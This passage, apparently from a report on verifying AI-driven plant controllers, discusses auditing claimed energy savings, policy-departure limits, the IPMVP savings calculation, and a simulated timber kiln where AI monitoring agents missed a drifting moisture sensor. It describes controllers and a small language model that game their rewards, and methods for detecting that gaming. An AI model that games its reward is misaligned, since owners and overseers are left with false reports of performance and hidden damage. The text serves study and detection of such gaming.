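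A plant's highest-reward hours may simply be the coolest nights, so the engineer should predict each hour's energy use from weather and load, then inspect the hours when actual use fell furthest below the prediction. Somebody has to visit the rooms or machines close to those hours, because the stored readings may look normal. This audit also misses harm that is spread evenly over time. For example, the controller that blew a jet at a cylinder from one side without pause would have had no unusual hours to inspect.

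### Departure as a limit or an alarm

Limiting how far a new controller departs from the old one sacrifices some of the real improvement. In the epidemic simulation, the limit on states and actions achieved only about 11% of the improvement from training on the true reward. Such limits also offer little protection against harm that was already common under the old controller. If the old controller sometimes cycled a compressor rapidly, the new one could do so somewhat more often without departing far from it.

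An owner can instead leave the controller free and treat a departure from the logs as a warning. *A gated Wordle testbed for hacking-vs-benign attribution from logs*, an exploratory study of a small language model that plays a word game, tried to estimate new policies' results by reweighting an old policy's logs. This method fails when the logs contain too few cases resembling what the new policy does, and it failed for every policy that the study had confirmed as reward hacking. But a policy can also depart from the logs because it has found something better, and the study needed a second signal from the logs to separate harmless changes from corrupted ones. The study used one training seed and a word game, so it is only weak evidence about plants.

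The estimate of departure can be wrong. In the epidemic and insulin simulations, the network that Liu and colleagues trained detected no visits to unfamiliar conditions by any controller, but they suspect it may have missed rare ones.

### Energy-savings verification

Companies that sell energy savings already have standards for proving them. The best known is the International Performance Measurement and Verification Protocol. Its basic calculation is

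saving = baseline energy − energy used after the change ± adjustments.

Routine adjustments account for things that vary all the time, such as weather and production. Non-routine adjustments account for changes to things that are normally fixed, such as a new wing on the building or longer opening hours. Making these adjustments requires good meters, a baseline period long enough to cover the plant's normal range of conditions, and somebody to document each adjustment.

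This calculation accounts for much of the effect of chance. It would have exposed the weakness in some of the company reports that gave a percentage with no baseline period or margin of error. But it only improves the measurement of energy use, so it leaves out machine wear and air quality unless the owner adds them to the contract. It also doesn't correct for selection if the seller tried several controllers and submitted the best.

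Non-routine adjustments need particular care with a learned controller. If a chiller starts to use more energy, whoever calculates the saving has to decide why. Treating the increase as an outside event raises the baseline and restores the reported saving, which would be a mistake if the controller had worn out the chiller.

### A drifting sensor in a timber kiln

Another AI system watching the plant might not catch such problems. According to the Swedish electronics magazine Elektroniktidningen, the Swedish research institute RISE tested this in a simulated sawmill, where AI agents monitored a kiln that dries timber. The agents could diagnose faults and request actions within preset limits. When a moisture sensor gradually began to give wrong readings, none of the tested models identified the fault, and no alarm went off even though the false readings led to damaged timber.

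This is a warning about relying on an AI monitor to detect sensor error. It wasn't reward gaming, since nothing in the account suggests that the agents were earning a reward from the sensor. Slow drift is hard to detect because each reading is close to the previous one and may be plausible by itself. The article doesn't name the models or give the number of runs, so we can't calculate a failure rate from the result.

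Joakim Eriksson, who built the simulator, told Elektroniktidningen that an agent is only as good as the information its tools give it. RISE is working on adding descriptions to industrial data, such as where a sensor sits, which unit it uses and what values are reasonable. A temperature of 50 degrees, for example, is normal in a timber kiln but may indicate a serious fault in a cooling system. The test is part of a project that will run until April 2029, according to Vinnova's *Operational Technology for Reliable Interoperability*. Better descriptions should help with readings that are impossible for the process, but less with a wrong moisture reading that is still within the normal range.

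Another approach is to distrust the reward wherever several estimates of it disagree. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) reports that this reduced reward hacking by up to 93.6% in simulated tests. The method assumes that errors in the reward are small wherever uncertainty is low. A drifting sensor can break that assumption, because estimates learned from the same false readings can agree and still be wrong.

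A second measurement that works differently would break the agreement, but it can be expensive. RISE's *Measurement of wood moisture content in a continuous timber kiln* explains that Swedish kilns rarely measure moisture during drying, because workers have to attach the probes before each batch and remove them afterwards, so mills often dry the wood too much. RISE and its partners spent three years on using a thermal camera to measure the moisture of whole stacks instead. A camera wouldn't share a probe's drift, though it would need its own calibration. For a mill that only wants to check a sensor, it may be cheaper to weigh a few boards from each batch, dry them fully in an oven and weigh them again.
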